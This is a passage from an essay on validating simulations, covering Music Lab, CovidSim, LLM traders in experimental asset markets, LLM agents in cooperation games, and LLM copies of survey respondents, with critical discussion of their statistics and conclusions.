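A good fit would be more convincing if the same economy could be rerun many times, but we can observe only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this problem by creating several histories of the same market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, to a website called Music Lab, where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In each of two experiments, the program randomly assigned about 1,400 people to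 an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others joined one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

All the worlds started with zero downloads and the same songs, but they ended up with different hits. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came first in one world and 40th in another, as Salganik recounts in *Bit by Bit*. Quality, which the researchers measured by a song's popularity in the independent group, still had some effect. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

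Two groups of 700 people would differ somewhat even without influence. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the songs' market shares in the two halves. In both experiments, market shares differed significantly more between the worlds than between the halves. Downloads were also more unequal in every world than in the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The change in layout may not fully explain this, because the participants also differed: 74% were female in the second experiment, compared with 36% in the first.

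Testing people individually would not have explained why the worlds differed. A later analysis of the data found that the share of listeners who downloaded a song after playing it was about the same in every world. The difference came entirely from which songs people chose to play. The participants' taste was the same everywhere, but more people played, and so downloaded, the songs that were lucky early on.

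Even a perfect simulation of Music Lab might well produce a different top song in any one run than a given real world did, just as two real worlds could differ from each other. Rejecting the simulation for this reason would mean discarding a correct model, and adjusting its parameters until "Lockdown" came first would fit it to a chance result. It would be better to run the simulation many times and check whether the real outcome falls within the range of results. But that test is easy to pass if the range is very wide, and a single history can't show how wide the range should be.

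Chance affects some features less. Downloads were more unequal in every influenced world than in the independent group, so a simulation should reproduce that difference in nearly every run. A single history can also contain many events of the same kind, such as thousands of daily price changes, which allow a stricter test than one final outcome.

### From uncertain inputs to uncertain forecasts

A single run also hides uncertainty about the parameters. CovidSim, an agent-based model from Imperial College London, simulates infections among people at home, school, university and work. Its forecasts helped shift British policy towards suppressing COVID-19 in March 2020. Researchers later examined how uncertainty in its 940 input parameters affected those forecasts. They narrowed the list to 19, replaced each fixed value with a plausible range, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two policy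 scenarios.

In the stricter scenario, which closed schools and imposed social distancing at a lower number of intensive-care cases, the original forecast was 8,700 deaths after 800 days. The average of the new runs was almost twice as high, and a few were five to six times as high. Relative to their means, the forecast varied 3.1 times as much as the average input (61% compared with 19.5%). In the looser scenario, the ratio was 2.0.

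The ratio mostly shows that uncertainties that seem modest one at a time can combine into a large one. It doesn't mean that interactions between simulated people tripled the error, because a forecast that just multiplied 19 independent inputs, each varying by 19.5%, would vary about five times as much as a single input. In the stricter scenario, three inputs accounted for about half of the variance: how long people are infected before they can infect others, how well social distancing works, and how soon infected people isolate.

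Even these wide ranges did not capture the actual number of deaths well. The simulated epidemic got going too slowly in both scenarios, probably because the real one had started earlier than the modellers assumed. Varying the parameters can't reveal an error that all the runs share. But the original forecasters had not claimed to predict the death count. Their main conclusion, that Britain would need several measures at once, doesn't depend on an exact number.

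### Detailed data and short horizons

Doyne Farmer, a leading advocate of agent-based economics, and his colleagues deal with these problems differently. According to Bouchaud, they use as much detailed data and expert knowledge as they can, especially to start the simulated economy in the same state as the real one. They then run it for only a short time. Over a few months, much of what happens follows from fairly fixed relationships, such as which materials an industry needs and how quickly its stocks run down, so uncertain rules of behaviour have less influence. Errors also have less time to grow.

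Bouchaud, who prefers another method, credits this approach with "remarkable results" for the British economy in the months after the COVID lockdown, and considers it immensely useful to policymakers over short periods. But this is only one episode, and an unusual one, because the lockdown itself determined which industries had to stop.

Researchers can also check short forecasts more often. They can test a model that forecasts the next quarter four times a year, but a 20-year forecast only once in 20 years. However, a good record in normal times provides little evidence about a boundary that the economy never approached during those years.

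Bouchaud replies that the long-run behaviour of these detailed models is less convincing so far, and that their results should become more sensitive to the parameters as the horizon grows. The models therefore can't yet be used to settle whether an economy can produce crises by itself, or what a policy will do over many years. For such questions, Bouchaud would rather use a simple model to explore possible scenarios. In the pandemic version of Mark-0, for example, easy credit for firms helped the economy recover but also raised inflation afterwards. Actual inflation rose some months after that study appeared. Bouchaud says it would be "preposterous" to call this a prediction. The match is weak evidence for the model, because a model that generates many scenarios has a good chance of including one that later happens.

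The two approaches suit different uses. Detailed data matter most for forecasting next quarter's output, while knowing where the boundaries are matters more for warning of a possible collapse. Predicting the long-run effect of a particular policy requires both, which neither approach has yet been shown to provide together.

### LLM simulations as draws from a distribution

Researchers who use LLM agents often count how many agents choose each strategy and report the result as a measurement. *Multi-Agent LLM Simulation as Approximate Posterior Inference Demands a Probabilistic Calibration Standard*, a 2026 position paper, proposes treating it as a sample instead. In this view, a simulation draws approximately from

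p(θ | E, c)

where θ describes the population (for example, the share of agents that use each strategy), E is the environment and c is the configuration of the prompt. Statisticians call this a posterior distribution, meaning the probabilities of different values of θ given what is already known. Because c is part of the formula, a result always belongs to a particular prompt.

The paper supports the proposal with three small experiments on a stylised population of 25 agents whose true mix of strategies was known. It measures error by total variation distance, the share of agents that would have to switch strategy to match the true mix. The distance fell from 0.21 after one round to 0.008 after 100, as expected when random errors average out.

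In the second experiment, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 increased the distance from 0.008 to 0.057. The results still converged precisely, but to the wrong mix, as happens when agents share an error.

The third experiment used simulation-based calibration. A researcher picks a true value at random from the range considered plausible, simulates data from it, produces a set of estimates from those data, and notes where the true value ranks among them. If the method works, every rank comes up about equally often over many repetitions. A chi-squared statistic measures how uneven the ranks are, and in this experiment a statistic above 16.92 counted as a failure. It was between 5.2 and 9.9 with the correct settings and between 1,571 and 1,727 with the wrong temperature.

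According to the paper, researchers should report a summary of the whole distribution, how the results change under different prior assumptions, a simulation-based calibration check, and whether different populations could have produced the same data. The last item, identifiability, addresses the problem of the two Mark-0 economies that looked the same until the labour law changed.

These checks would catch many errors of inference, but passing them doesn't make LLM agents resemble people. In the experiments, the true mix was known and a temperature of 1 was correct by design, but nobody knows the true mix of a real electorate or market in advance, and no temperature is guaranteed to reproduce it. Simulation-based calibration can show that a method recovers the values a researcher put into the simulation, but human data is needed to test whether those values describe real people.

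## LLM traders in laboratory markets

Laboratory markets can supply human data to compare with simulations. Economists have run them with paid participants for decades. The experimenter sets the dividends and the interest rate, so anyone can calculate what the asset is worth and measure exactly how far its price is from that value. This isn't possible on a real stock exchange, where nobody knows the correct price. Experimenters can also restart a laboratory market from the same state as often as the budget allows, which they can't do with a real economy. Researchers can therefore replace the people with LLM agents, keep the rules, and compare the results.

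### Two markets with a known price

In the first design, a call auction, each trader starts with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. Cash earns 5% interest per round, and each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, which averages 0.7. After the last round, the experimenter buys back every share for 14. A share's fundamental value is therefore 14 throughout, because 14 units of cash also earn 0.7 per round. In each round, all traders submit their bids and offers at once, and the program picks the single price at which the most shares trade. Nobody can borrow or sell short. Paying more than 14 makes sense only for a trader who expects to sell at a higher price before the end.

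The second design is the positive-feedback market described earlier, in which six participants forecast prices for 50 periods. Its price is (average forecast + 3)/1.05, where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 comes from the 5% interest rate. The fundamental value is therefore 3/0.05 = 60.

This market has two versions. In the one Heemeijer and colleagues used, participants forecast the price the rule is about to produce. In the other, they forecast the price one period after that, and the rule uses their forecast to set the current price. This small change in timing makes bubbles far easier to produce.

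To see why, call the price minus 60 the excess. In both versions, the excess equals the average forecast excess divided by 1.05. Suppose everyone expects the excess to keep growing by its latest factor, g per period. In the first version, traders extrapolate one period ahead, so the excess grows by a factor of g/1.05. This is always less than g, so every upswing slows down. In the second version, they have to extrapolate two periods ahead from the last price they saw, so the excess grows by a factor of g²/1.05, which is more than g whenever g is above 1.05. In this version, growth of 3% slows to 1% and then turns into a decline, but growth of 10% speeds up to 15% and then 26%.

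People's behaviour fits this calculation. In the first version, prices swung slowly around 60 or stayed a little above it. Cars Hommes and colleagues ran the second version with six groups and published the results in 2008. Five groups produced large bubbles, and the highest price in each group averaged about 790 across all six. The program limited how far prices could rise by rejecting forecasts above 1,000. Participants learned of this limit only if they tried to exceed it.

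### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as forecasters

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran the first version, with both positive and negative feedback, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2024. With negative feedback, GPT-4 agents reached the equilibrium price in 10 to 15 periods, compared with about 10 for people, while GPT-3.5 agents needed about 25. With positive feedback, GPT-3.5 agents produced large swings, slower than those of human groups, and GPT-4 agents soon settled slightly above 60.

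In markets with positive feedback, both people and LLM agents followed trends. On average, people added about two thirds of the latest price change to their forecasts. GPT-4 agents added about as much, and GPT-3.5 agents added more. In markets with negative feedback, neither people nor LLM agents followed trends consistently.

However, the LLM agents varied less than people. Human forecasters in the positive-feedback markets fell into two groups. One group started from the last price and added the trend, while the other also gave weight to their own earlier forecasts. The LLM agents had no distinct group that used only the last price and the trend.

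The similarity to people also depended on how many of its own earlier answers, including the reasoning, each agent could see. The experimenters chose this number, which has no obvious human counterpart. Every agent saw the full price history. GPT-4 markets converged when agents saw three or more of their earlier answers. When agents saw only one, the markets didn't converge under either kind of feedback.

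One bubble among GPT-3.5 traders ended after an agent made a forecast that contradicted its own explanation, a cause that would be hard to find in a human market. Just as the price stopped rising, the agent cut its forecast by 2.5 while writing that it expected the price to rise further. The other agents then reacted to the stalled price, and it began to fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch between forecast and explanation to noise from the high temperature setting. Reading only the agents' explanations would not have revealed the cause.

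### Two similar auctions with different results

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested six models separately in the call auction. They ran three 30-round markets for each model, with 20 copies of it in each market. They also ran 19 markets with about 18 people in each.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price close to 14, with typical (root-mean-square) errors of 0.7 and 0.9. Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced small bubbles that burst, and GPT-3.5 a steady rise without a crash. Gemini 1.5 Pro sold shares for less than 14 before the price recovered, whereas most human groups traded above 14. The average price in the human markets was typically about 21 away from 14, while the largest typical error for any model was about 5. Henning and colleagues conclude that LLM traders are too rational to stand in for people in such experiments.

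Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran nearly the same auction for 20 rounds with 14 models and reached a different conclusion. Averaged over all the models, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, as in human bubbles. But the models differed widely. DeepSeek V3 priced the share almost perfectly, while GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B had typical errors of more than 10. Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size from the same company, had a typical error of 0.2, so a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

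Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a bubble. Ouyang and Sui count any price above 14. By that definition, Henning and colleagues also found many bubbles, since the average price was 14.65 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14.94 with GPT-4o. Even the largest errors in Ouyang and Sui's study were about half the human figure. Both studies therefore suggest that LLM bubbles in this auction are smaller than human ones.

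But the choice of models and definitions can't fully explain the difference, because two models appear in both studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a typical error of 4.3 in Ouyang and Sui's markets and 0.7 in Henning and colleagues', while GPT-4o had errors of 5.3 and 0.9. The larger errors are unlikely to come from not knowing the correct price, because Ouyang and Sui told the agents that the share was always worth exactly 14. They also called the agents rational, profit-maximising participants. Henning and colleagues gave the dividends, the interest rate and the buyback price but did not state the value in every round.

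Other differences between the studies may matter more. Ouyang and Sui showed agents the last three rounds of prices, which may have made a recent rise more prominent. Henning and colleagues warned agents that shares bought for more than 14 near the end might lose money, and that other traders might make mistakes. The number of rounds also differed, and the companies may have updated the models in the meantime. Neither team tried the other's prompt on the same models, so nobody can tell which difference was responsible.

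Ouyang and Sui showed that prompts can have effects of this size. For each of 20 habits of thought, they wrote one instruction to encourage it and one to discourage it, and they gave the same instruction to every trader in a market. Without an instruction, the average price was about 17. Telling traders to believe that old rules of valuation no longer applied raised it to 22.5, and telling them to chase trends raised it to 22.3. Discouraging extrapolation lowered it to 14.7. The paper's text describes these figures as scores for the habits, but they are apparently average prices.

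Most of the instructions to encourage a bias had no clear effect, but making every trader more averse to losses brought the average price down to 14.1, closer to the correct value than any attempt to remove a bias did. An individual bias can therefore bring the price closer to the correct value if it makes traders unwilling to speculate. Lopez Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* also finds that LLM traders are very sensitive to their instructions and keep following them even when they lose money.

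Ouyang and Sui point to other similarities with human markets. When bids exceeded offers in one round, the price tended to rise in the next, and traders exchanged more shares when their forecasts differed more. These patterns would be stronger evidence if the study had included a market of random traders, because an auction might produce some of them regardless of how the traders make decisions.

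### Fifteen models in one forecasting market

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) used the second version of the forecasting market, in which people had produced large bubbles. They tested 15 models, filling each market with six copies of one model and running it 6 to 20 times. They counted a bubble only if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row.

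Five of the 15 models produced bubbles: o3-mini, o3, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Prices stayed at or very near 60 with Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5 Mini. With the other seven models, prices drifted or fluctuated without forming a bubble, and at least 79% of the agents made forecasts that were biased according to a statistical test.

| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Average peak | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to lose half of it |
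|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 83% | 204 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 255 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 425 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 430 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 145 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 187 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 76 | 95 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | 61 | – | – |
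| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 | – | – |

(The last two columns cover only runs with a bubble.)

Saxena and colleagues consider Qwen3-14B the model most similar to people overall, and a better description of them than standard economic theory, which assumes that forecasters make no systematic errors. But its bubbles grew in about 7 periods and deflated slowly, while human bubbles took about 16 periods to grow and then collapsed quickly. Comparing only the size and frequency of bubbles would not reveal this difference.

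If five of six human groups produce a bubble, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. A model that produces a bubble 40% of the time and one that does so 95% of the time would both be consistent with the human results.

The models that produced bubbles seemed to differ from the rest in how steeply they extrapolated and in their ability. Saxena and colleagues measured extrapolation outside the market by showing every model the same slightly accelerating price series and asking for a forecast. They measured ability by scores on three tests of mathematics, science and coding. Models with low scores tended not to extrapolate steeply enough to produce bubbles, and those with high scores generally forecast 60. The models in between produced bubbles if they extrapolated steeply. Fifteen models are too few to establish this rule, but the rule would explain why a more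 capable model can produce a less accurate market.

An experiment with Qwen3-14B provides firmer evidence, because researchers can turn this model's reasoning on or off while leaving everything else the same. It produced a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with reasoning off. Saxena and colleagues then left reasoning off but added an instruction to look for curved trends, such as exponential growth, and bubbles appeared in 52% of another 40 runs. The model's name is therefore not enough to identify what a study tested. Temperature and memory mattered much less. Across nine combinations of the two settings, Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in 56 of 58 runs.

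### One mixed market, fifty different histories

Of the 15 models so far, only Qwen3-32B gave inconsistent results when it traded with copies of itself, producing a bubble in some runs but not in others. A real market is unlikely to contain copies of just one model, so several of these studies also ran markets with a mix of models.

Ouyang and Sui paired models in markets of 24 agents, with 12 agents running each model. For some pairs, the pricing error fell between the errors of the two models alone, but for others it was about as large as the worse model's. The typical error was 0.2 in markets with only Llama 3.3 70B agents and 2.9 in mixed markets that included them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 4.3 alone and 1.6 in mixed markets. These figures are averages, so they don't show how much results varied between markets with the same setup.

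Henning and colleagues ran three markets with four copies of each of their six models. The price stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third had a clear bubble. They took this as evidence that LLM traders are mostly rational. But with one bubble in three runs, the true rate of bubbles could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

Saxena and colleagues tested six models, each of which behaved consistently when trading only with copies of itself. Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think always produced bubbles, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini kept prices at or near 60, and R1-Llama and Gemma did neither. The study also included a mixed market with one agent from each model. In 50 runs of this market that differed only in their random numbers, 26 produced a bubble and 24 did not.

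| Outcome | Temperature 1.0 (50 runs) | Temperature 0.7 (17 runs) | Temperature 0.3 (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bubble, calm prices | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| No bubble, some volatility | 18% | 24% | 25% |
| Bubble, volatile mainly in the first half | 30% | 12% | 45% |
| Bubble, volatile mainly in the second half | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Bubble, volatile in both halves | 10% | 29% | 10% |

Lowering the temperature did not make the market predictable. Bubbles still appeared in 41% of runs at a temperature of 0.7 and 55% at 0.3. At a temperature of 1.0, some markets stayed calm for 25 periods before a bubble formed, so a calm first half did not rule out a later bubble.

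Variation among the agents can't fully explain the varied outcomes, because copies of one model also made different forecasts in nearly every case, yet their markets usually ended the same way. Saxena and colleagues attribute them to the mixture of forecasting methods, but don't work out exactly how the mixture produces them.

The price rule suggests that two agents could stop most bubbles by always forecasting 60. If the other four extrapolate the latest growth of the price's excess over 60, the average forecast excess is only two thirds of what those four expect. Growth then speeds up only if it is already above 57.5% per period, compared with 5% when all six extrapolate. If the two agents switch to following the trend, the threshold falls back to 5%, and a rise that would have died out can accelerate instead. Small differences in early prices could determine whether the two agents switch.

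In some runs, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini cannot both have forecast 60 throughout. If they had, the price could not have risen above about 657 (Saxena and colleagues give 654.5), even if the other four traders had forecast the limit of 1,000. Actual prices in those runs went well above that.

A study with few runs could easily miss this variation. If the chance of a bubble is 52%, three runs will all end the same way about a quarter of the time, and a researcher would then report that the market always produces bubbles or never does. Even 50 runs leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on either side of the estimate. As with Music Lab, comparing a single run with a real market's history would show very little.

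### How the traders adapted to each other

Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents to see how a model's behavior changes when it trades with a different model. In markets made up only of copies of itself, each of the two models had forecast 60 or very close to it. In the mixed markets, both again started near 60 but then followed the trend.

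This was a sensible response to the payment rule. A forecaster earns up to 1,300 points per period but nothing if the error is 7 or more, so forecasting 60 while the price is at 500 earns nothing. Like the sophisticated firms in Haltiwanger and Waldman's argument, an agent that understands the mistake still does best by going along with it.

According to its written explanations, GPT-5 Mini first combined the fundamental value with the trend and later relied on the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to base its forecasts on what it predicted the others would forecast. It averaged 536 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini and 388 for the Qwen3-14B agents in Gemini's markets.

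Gemini-3-Flash also made the bubbles grow and collapse faster. With six Qwen3-14B agents, the price took 6.6 periods to reach its peak and another 8.6 to lose half its height. Replacing one of the six with Gemini-3-Flash shortened these times to 6.1 and 5.9, while replacing it with GPT-5 Mini lengthened them to 9.2 and 9.2. Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini-3-Flash increased volatility and GPT-5 Mini dampened it. They report a significance test for the difference in earnings but not for these times, and Gemini-3-Flash had only a small effect on the time to the peak. Neither model prevented a bubble in any run.

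The two models had looked almost identical when each traded only with copies of itself. That test could not have shown which model would calm a bubble and which would make it sharper, because neither had ever faced a rising price.

### Had the models seen the experiment before?

The human experiment was published in 2008, so a model's training data may include accounts of it. Saxena and colleagues checked for this by searching the agents' explanations for telltale words, such as the names of the original researchers. They also showed each model the instructions and asked which experiment they came from, what that experiment had found and how high its bubbles had risen.

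Four models (o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1) identified the experiment and its main result. Gemini-2.5-Flash identified only the result. The other ten, including Qwen3-14B, showed no sign of recognising the experiment. No model reported that the bubbles had come close to 1,000, and most estimated between 100 and 300. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price rule in its explanations, although nobody had given it the rule. That knowledge may have helped it outperform the Qwen3-14B agents.

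Saxena and colleagues conclude that memory of the experiment did not drive their main results. The strongest evidence is that four of the five models that knew of the experiment or its result did not produce bubbles among copies of themselves, so they were not simply re-enacting what people had done. Their knowledge could still have had an effect, since a model may behave differently once it recognises a test, even if it can't recall the details. Saxena and colleagues regard o3's bubbles as weaker evidence about simulating people than Qwen3-14B's.

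### From markets of copies to real ones

Lee (2026), of the Federal Reserve, tests AI agents' decisions individually because whole markets are difficult to simulate, and finds that the agents follow the crowd less than people do. Lee infers that AI traders could reduce the risks that herding poses to financial stability. This inference needs a further test because, as the experiments with Gemini-3-Flash show, a trader that ignores the crowd in one setting may follow it in another if doing so is profitable.

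It is also unclear how often mixing models makes a market unpredictable. Saxena and colleagues found large variation between runs in only one mixture, while the markets with five Qwen3-14B agents produced a bubble every time. Most of the models in these four studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may stay at 60 for longer or exploit a trend more skilfully. To learn how a particular mixture behaves, researchers will have to run it dozens of times in the expected proportions.

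## Do accurate individuals give accurate totals, and the reverse?

Comparing a simulated price with a human one tests only the total. To test the individuals too, researchers need a record of what each person did and what that person had just seen. One experiment on cooperation provides such a record. It placed more than 1,200 people in networks and recorded all their choices. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLM agents.

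### A similar total from different individuals

In each round, every player chose either to cooperate with all of their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 points each. A defector earned 10 from a cooperating neighbour, who earned nothing from the defector, and two defectors earned nothing from each other. Defecting therefore never earned a player less than cooperating, but if everyone defected, everyone earned nothing. This kind of game is called a Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other was an uneven network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each.

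The LLM agents had the same payoffs, networks and information as the human players. Their prompts called the two choices "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to recognise. The researchers first tried nine open-weight models on the lattice. The models cooperated at very different rates, and the researchers kept a version of Llama 4 because its total was closest to the human total.

Cooperation among the Llama agents fell in the early rounds and then settled, as it had among people. Like people, they cooperated about equally often on both networks, although theory predicts more cooperation on the uneven one. They cooperated somewhat less often than people did, at 29% compared with 37% on the lattice and 31% compared with 41% on the uneven network.

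Individual agents matched people less well. On the lattice, the standard deviation of players' cooperation rates was 0.170 among people and 0.069 among the agents. If identical agents each cooperated at random 29% of the time over 50 rounds, their rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.064 by chance, so the Llama agents may hardly have differed from one another. Varying their temperatures or personas had little effect. On the uneven network, the standard deviations were much closer, at 0.148 for the agents and 0.158 for people.

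The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, with one line for players who had just cooperated themselves and another for those who had defected. The agents' responses were often steeper and were not linear. On the lattice, their response after defecting sloped the opposite way from people's. After cooperating, their chance of cooperating again typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points.

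Some of the human players may have chosen at random, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of the LLM agents with agents that tossed a coin. On the lattice, the correlation between simulated and human changes from round to round rose from 0.28 to 0.47. The typical error in the response after cooperating fell from 40 to 26 points, which is still large. When the experimenters reshuffled everyone's neighbours after every round, adding random agents lowered the correlation between the simulated and human paths of cooperation. The researchers chose 20% after trying several values, so the improvement partly results from fitting. The random agents also cooperate half the time, which by itself would raise average cooperation on the lattice from 29% to about 33%.

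### Why a matching total cannot identify the rule

Equifinality, where different individual rules produce the same aggregate pattern, explains how such different agents could produce a similar total. Suppose every agent cooperates with probability a + bx, where x is the share of the population that cooperated in the last round. The population is at rest when x = a + bx, so

x = a/(1 − b)

The three rules below give the same total. The last column shows what happens if a bonus for cooperating adds 5 percentage points to a.

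| Individual rule | Share cooperating | Share cooperating after the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the others (a = 0.40, b = 0) | 40% | 45% |
| Follow them moderately (a = 0.20, b = 0.5) | 40% | 50% |
| Follow them strongly (a = 0.08, b = 0.8) | 40% | 65% |

A researcher who knew only that 40% of people cooperate could not choose between these rules, however precise the figure. Tracking that share over time would help, because a disturbance is multiplied by b in each round. After three rounds, about half of it remains if b is 0.8, but only an eighth if b is 0.5. Recording how individuals respond to different values of x would reveal b directly. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that for LLM agents, too, observing a regularity in a population does not identify the individual conditions sufficient to generate it.

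Choosing a model for its aggregate fit weakens the evidence further. The chosen Llama model missed the human cooperation rate of 37% by 8 points. If nine models had average cooperation rates that were random numbers between 0 and 100%, the closest would still fall within 8 points of the human rate nearly four times out of five. Picking the best of nine is a form of calibration, so the match used to choose the model can't also validate it.

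Results that the researchers didn't use to select the model are better evidence. They selected it by its results on the lattice, so its similar level of cooperation on the uneven network is evidence for the model. They didn't use its responses to neighbours to select it either, and the model failed on that test.

Simulated economies have the same problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?*, compared LLM households with real US households, using the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations, which covers topics such as inflation, jobs and spending. They note that most such research tries to reproduce well-known patterns of the whole economy and often doesn't check the households' decisions.

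The LLM households responded too weakly to trends, and many gave the same typical answers. A simulated economy could have realistic average inflation expectations despite both faults. But if prices started to rise quickly, its households would adjust too little, and there would be too few unusual households to react first. Liu and colleagues also found signs that the LLM may have been trained on some of the data. They report that giving the agents explicit chains of cause and effect from the economic literature brought their responses closer to human trends and made them more varied.

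### How well LLM copies match real people

If a matching total doesn't validate the individuals, a researcher could start by making each agent resemble a particular person. Park, Zou and colleagues did this for 1,052 US adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewed each person for two hours about their life and views, and the participants then answered surveys and played economic games for money. The revised version of November 2026 uses Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate the participants.

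On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the copies chose the same answer as the person 72.8% of the time. The people themselves repeated their answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, so the copies closed about two thirds of the gap between that method and people's own consistency. Copies given only a person's demographic details scored 60.4%, barely better than the most common answer.

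*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) scored the copies' answers by how close they were on the scale to the real people's answers. The copies reached 87.7% of the human ceiling, but random guessing already reached 72%. Some of the totals were also far off. About 45% of the people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, while only 4% of their copies refused it.

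Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on the same people and their copies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the copies scored 0.748. An LLM that knew only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, one that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and those of their copies averaged only 0.20. The copies varied less than the people on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

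An example from Peng and colleagues shows why one accuracy score is not enough. Two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. One pair of simulated copies answers 3 and 3, which gives the right average but loses the difference between the two people. Another pair answers 3 and 5, which preserves the difference but raises the average from 3 to 4. Both pairs get the same accuracy score because every copy is off by 1.

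Park and colleagues' copies did better on variety, probably because they used a newer model and the questions were closer to what people had already talked about. The standard deviation of their answers was 0.87 of the human one, compared with 0.70 for copies built only from demographic details. Even this smaller loss of variety could completely change the total in a population where each person has a threshold for joining in. In Granovetter's crowd with an average threshold of 25%, everyone riots if the standard deviation is 13 points. If it is 0.87 of that, or 11.3 points, only about 2% riot. The survey didn't measure thresholds, so this is only an illustration.

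The copies' opinions were also too strongly correlated, with an average correlation strength of 0.21 between pairs of survey questions, compared with 0.12 among people. A society of such copies would be divided into clearer ideological camps than the real one even before its members interacted.

Richer information did not help with the economic games, where the copies predicted individual choices no better than the sample average did. This is a serious weakness for simulations of markets, which depend on what people do when money is at stake. Park and colleagues warn that accurate copies of individuals don't guarantee an accurate simulation of the population.

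These surveys also did not test how a copy reacts to other people, because everyone answered alone and no answer changed what anyone else saw. In the cooperation example, a survey that measured every agent's usual cooperation rate perfectly would give 40% under all three rules, but it would not measure b, which determines how agents respond to one another.

### One neighbour or several

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, tried to measure this missing response directly. An LLM agent saw a neighbour's opinion as a number from 0 to 100 and then stated its own. Yang varied the neighbour's number to measure the coupling gain, which is how far the agent's stated opinion moves when the neighbour's moves by one unit. The gain was 0.43 for DeepSeek, 0.28 for Qwen, 0.25 for Gemini, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude. The estimates were precise and hardly changed when Yang reworded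 the prompt.

Yang tested whether these figures predict how easily a group reaches agreement, using discussions in which six agents running on the same model exchanged written arguments. The Claude and GPT-5.5 groups converged, ending with average spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points. The DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed divided, with spreads of 59 to 76. Based on the figures, DeepSeek agents should have agreed most easily and Claude agents least easily, because DeepSeek had the highest coupling gain and Claude and GPT-5.5 had the two lowest.

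A second measurement predicted the outcome much better. Yang showed an agent written arguments from a whole group that disagreed with it, and measured how far the agent moved towards the group's view. This pull was about 0.2 for Claude and GPT-5.5, and practically zero for the other three. Across 16 models, including 11 with open weights, the correlation between the pull and the final spread of opinion was −0.70, so models with a stronger pull tended to end in closer agreement. This correlation would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.008), but it accounts for only about half of the variation between models. The measurement is useful in practice, but its success is less surprising because it closely resembles the discussion it predicts.

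Simple models of opinion can't explain how an agent could follow one neighbour but ignore a group. They are additive, meaning that an agent responds to a weighted sum of its neighbours' opinions, with no negative weights. If each neighbour has a weight of w, moving one of them by a unit changes the sum by w, and moving five changes it by 5w. If the agent averages its neighbours' opinions instead, five who move together have the same effect as one would if it were the only neighbour. Influence may therefore level off as the group grows, but it should not disappear. An agent that responds to a single neighbour with a gain of 0.43 should respond to a united group with a gain of at least 0.43.

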